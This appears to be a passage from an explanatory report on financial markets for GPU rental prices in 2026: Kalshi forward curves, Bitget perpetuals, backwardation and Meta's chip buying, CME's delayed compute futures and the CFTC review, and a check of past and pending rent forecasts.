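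### Prediction markets

Kalshi, a regulated US prediction market, has the most accessible public forward prices. It launched forward curves for the B200, H200 and A100 on 14 July 2026, with contracts that run up to a year ahead and settle on Ornn's index, according to Augment Pulse's *Kalshi priced compute. OpenAI's exposure may be different*.

The Block's *Crypto-style derivatives reach AI compute ahead of planned CME and ICE futures* explains how they work. A contract might pay $1 if a B200 rents for more than $7 an hour at the end of the year, and nothing otherwise. If it trades at 40 cents, traders put the chance at roughly 40%. Several such contracts together give an expected rent. Suppose the contract for "above $5" trades at 80 cents, "above $7" at 40 cents and "above $9" at 10 cents:

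| Rent | Implied chance | Typical rent in the range |
|---|---|---|
| Below $5 | 20% | $4 |
| $5 to $7 | 40% | $6 |
| $7 to $9 | 30% | $8 |
| Above $9 | 10% | $10 |

The average of the typical rents, weighted by their probabilities, is $6.60. Like other forward prices, this figure includes a risk premium, and a few trades can move it if the market is small.

Dune's *AI trade in prediction markets and perpetuals* found that Kalshi's prices implied an H100 rent of about $2.75 an hour in August, up from about $1.70 in March, and that "no market prices a collapse". Ornn's H100 index was $2.69 in early August, so traders expected little change. The index rose to $3.28 within a month.

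Traders can also bet on GPU rents through "perpetuals", which the cryptocurrency exchange Bitget launched for the H100 and B200 in September, with up to ten times leverage (Bacudo, 2026, *Bitget launches GPU rental-price perpetuals for traders*). Because these contracts have no end date, their prices can't show what traders expect rents to be in 2028. Wood Mackenzie said in September that banks and developers were still making long-term decisions without a reliable forward curve.

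### John Arnold and backwardation

In mid-2026 John Arnold, a former energy trader who sits on Meta's board, said that compute was in backwardation, meaning that compute for immediate delivery cost more than compute for later delivery. According to MBI Deep Dives, this pattern would fit a market whose participants expect supply to catch up and chips to improve.

Arnold became known for betting against a lasting shortage. In 2006 the hedge fund Amaranth had bet heavily that gaps between natural gas prices for different months would persist. Arnold bet that they would narrow, and won. MBI Deep Dives sees the same instinct in his remark about compute, but doubts that experience with gas helps much when demand depends on what AI will be able to do.

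Meta was buying large amounts of compute at the time. This can make sense even if a board member expected compute to get cheaper, because Meta uses it to sell advertising and train models, so its return doesn't depend on the rental price. If a $30,000 chip will cost $20,100 next year, waiting saves about $12,900, including about $3,000 in interest. A chip that earns Meta $3 an hour after running costs would bring in $26,280 over that year, so Meta should buy now. At $1 an hour, it would bring in only $8,760, so Meta should wait.

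Oil traders call the benefit of having the physical product on hand a "convenience yield". For Meta, the benefit of having chips now includes keeping up with Google and OpenAI, which could be worth more than any saving from waiting. Land, power and chip orders also take years to arrange, so a company that waits for lower prices may end up behind those that ordered earlier. Backwardation is a bigger problem for a neocloud, because rent is all it earns from its chips.

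### The delayed CME futures

Futures are standardised forward contracts that trade on an exchange. In August 2026 CME Group, which runs some of the world's largest futures markets, announced that on 5 October it would list futures on H100 and B200 rents. The contracts would let traders take positions up to three years ahead, much further than on Kalshi.

Dina (2026) reported in *Nvidia GPU rentals become a tradable commodity on 5 October* that each contract covers a month's rent for one GPU, or about 730 GPU-hours, and settles in cash against Silicon Data's indices. A neocloud could sell a contract for next June at $2.60 an hour. If the index came out at $2.00, the neocloud would receive $0.60 × 730 = $438, offsetting the lower rent on one GPU. An AI company worried about rising rents would buy the contract instead.

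The protection works only if the index moves with the company's own rents. Transformer's *Will bets on price of compute help or harm AI economy* cites Silicon Data's finding that the performance of rented Nvidia GPUs can vary by up to 38%. A company with unusually good or bad machines could gain or lose on the contract without an equal change in its rent.

In August CME's regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), asked the public how exchanges should handle compute contracts. On 21 September it extended its review of CME's plan by 45 days, to 9 November, because the contracts raised "novel or complex" issues, according to 金融界's *AI算力期货10月上市计划生变* (2026). The planned launch date of 5 October passed without any trading.

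The CFTC then asked for more time. In a letter of 4 November, CME agreed to wait at least another 60 days, provided other regulated exchanges couldn't list similar contracts in the meantime. 金融界's *华尔街AI算力期货梦再受挫！美国监管机构推迟批准，首批交易至少等到2027年* (2026) concluded that trading would start in early 2027 at the earliest. So CME still had no futures prices for compute in early December.

The CFTC's main concern is manipulation, since a few large providers could influence an index. Tomasz Piskorski, a finance professor at Columbia, warned that related companies could trade with each other to create an impression of demand. Andrawes Bahou, who runs the index provider Compute Desk, argued that indices based on on-demand and short-term rentals were especially easy to manipulate. Bahou has a commercial interest in the issue because Compute Desk competes with Silicon Data, but it does take less money to move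 prices in a small market.

CME's chief executive, Terry Duffy, objected to the long review because Kalshi already offered a similar product (Bautzer, 2026, *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures*). Nodal and Architect, two other American exchanges, were still seeking approval in mid-November (Srinivasan, 2026, *Compute Desk raises $45m to build clearing infrastructure for compute futures*). On 3 December, *Perpetuals.com and Compute Desk Bring Benchmark-Settled GPU Compute Futures* (2026) announced quarterly contracts on four Nvidia chips for a trading venue regulated in the European Union. The investor Andreessen Horowitz had warned the CFTC that trading could move offshore if the United States had no market of its own.

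### How past forecasts turned out

In 2024 and 2025, most of the industry expected H100 rents to keep falling as Blackwell chips arrived. The midpoint for one-year contracts did fall, from $2.35 in the second quarter of 2024 to $1.70 in October 2025, but by March 2026 it was back at $2.35.

Blackwell GPUs arrived in volume, as forecasters expected, but they wrongly assumed that this supply would satisfy demand, which AI coding agents then increased.

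According to 2ooks, SemiAnalysis predicted in April 2026 that rents would instead keep rising. This was correct for Blackwell chips. On Ornn's index, the B200 rose 80%, from $4.95 an hour in April to $8.92 in early December, despite a 13% fall between 20 July and 17 August. Semafor's *The future of AI is an AI futures market* reported in late May that Blackwell rents had doubled since February, but part of that increase came before the forecast.

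The H100 forecast is harder to judge. Silicon Data's index was at $2.64 in May and the neocloud transaction index was at $2.74 in October, but the two cover different deals. Amazon, Nebius and Runpod all raised their H100 prices in the second half of the year, which supports the forecast. But SemiAnalysis didn't say how much prices would rise or until when, so even a small increase would have counted as a success. A single correct forecast, made after the shortage had begun, is also weak evidence that SemiAnalysis can predict when the shortage will end.

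### Forecasts that can be checked

| Forecast | Date | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Dwarkesh Patel: compute gets much more expensive if AI revenue grows tenfold a year while compute grows threefold | July 2026 | Whether Anthropic's yearly revenue rate reaches $100 billion by the end of 2026 and about $1 trillion a year later |
| Dylan Patel: most compute sells for under $20 million per megawatt, or about $4.80 per GPU-hour | August 2026 | New multi-year contracts at the end of 2027 |
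| Anthropic: newly leased capacity will cost less than the short-term compute it replaces | 2026 | Anthropic's compute costs once the new data centres open |
| CoreWeave: customers are competing for 130,000 GPUs whose contracts end in 2027 | 2026 | Whether customers renew, and at what share of the old price |

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about $17 billion, an annual rate of $68 billion. Another quarter of 47% growth would raise that rate to $100 billion, the bottom of Dwarkesh Patel's range for the end of 2026. Growing from there to $1 trillion by the end of 2027 would require growth of about 78% per quarter.

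The neocloud transaction index can be used to test forecasts of H100 rents, provided its method stays the same. It stood at $2.74 in October 2026. If rents follow hardware costs down by 33% a year, it will be about $1.84 in October 2027. The 18% to 22% yearly fall in *A Defaultable-Commodity Framework* would put it at $2.13 to $2.24. A price above $2.74 would mean that growing demand was still raising rents by more than the chip's age was lowering them.

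TSMC and Dylan Patel expect chips and memory to stay scarce for most of 2027. If prices drop sharply before the shortage eases, weaker demand would be a more likely explanation than new supply.
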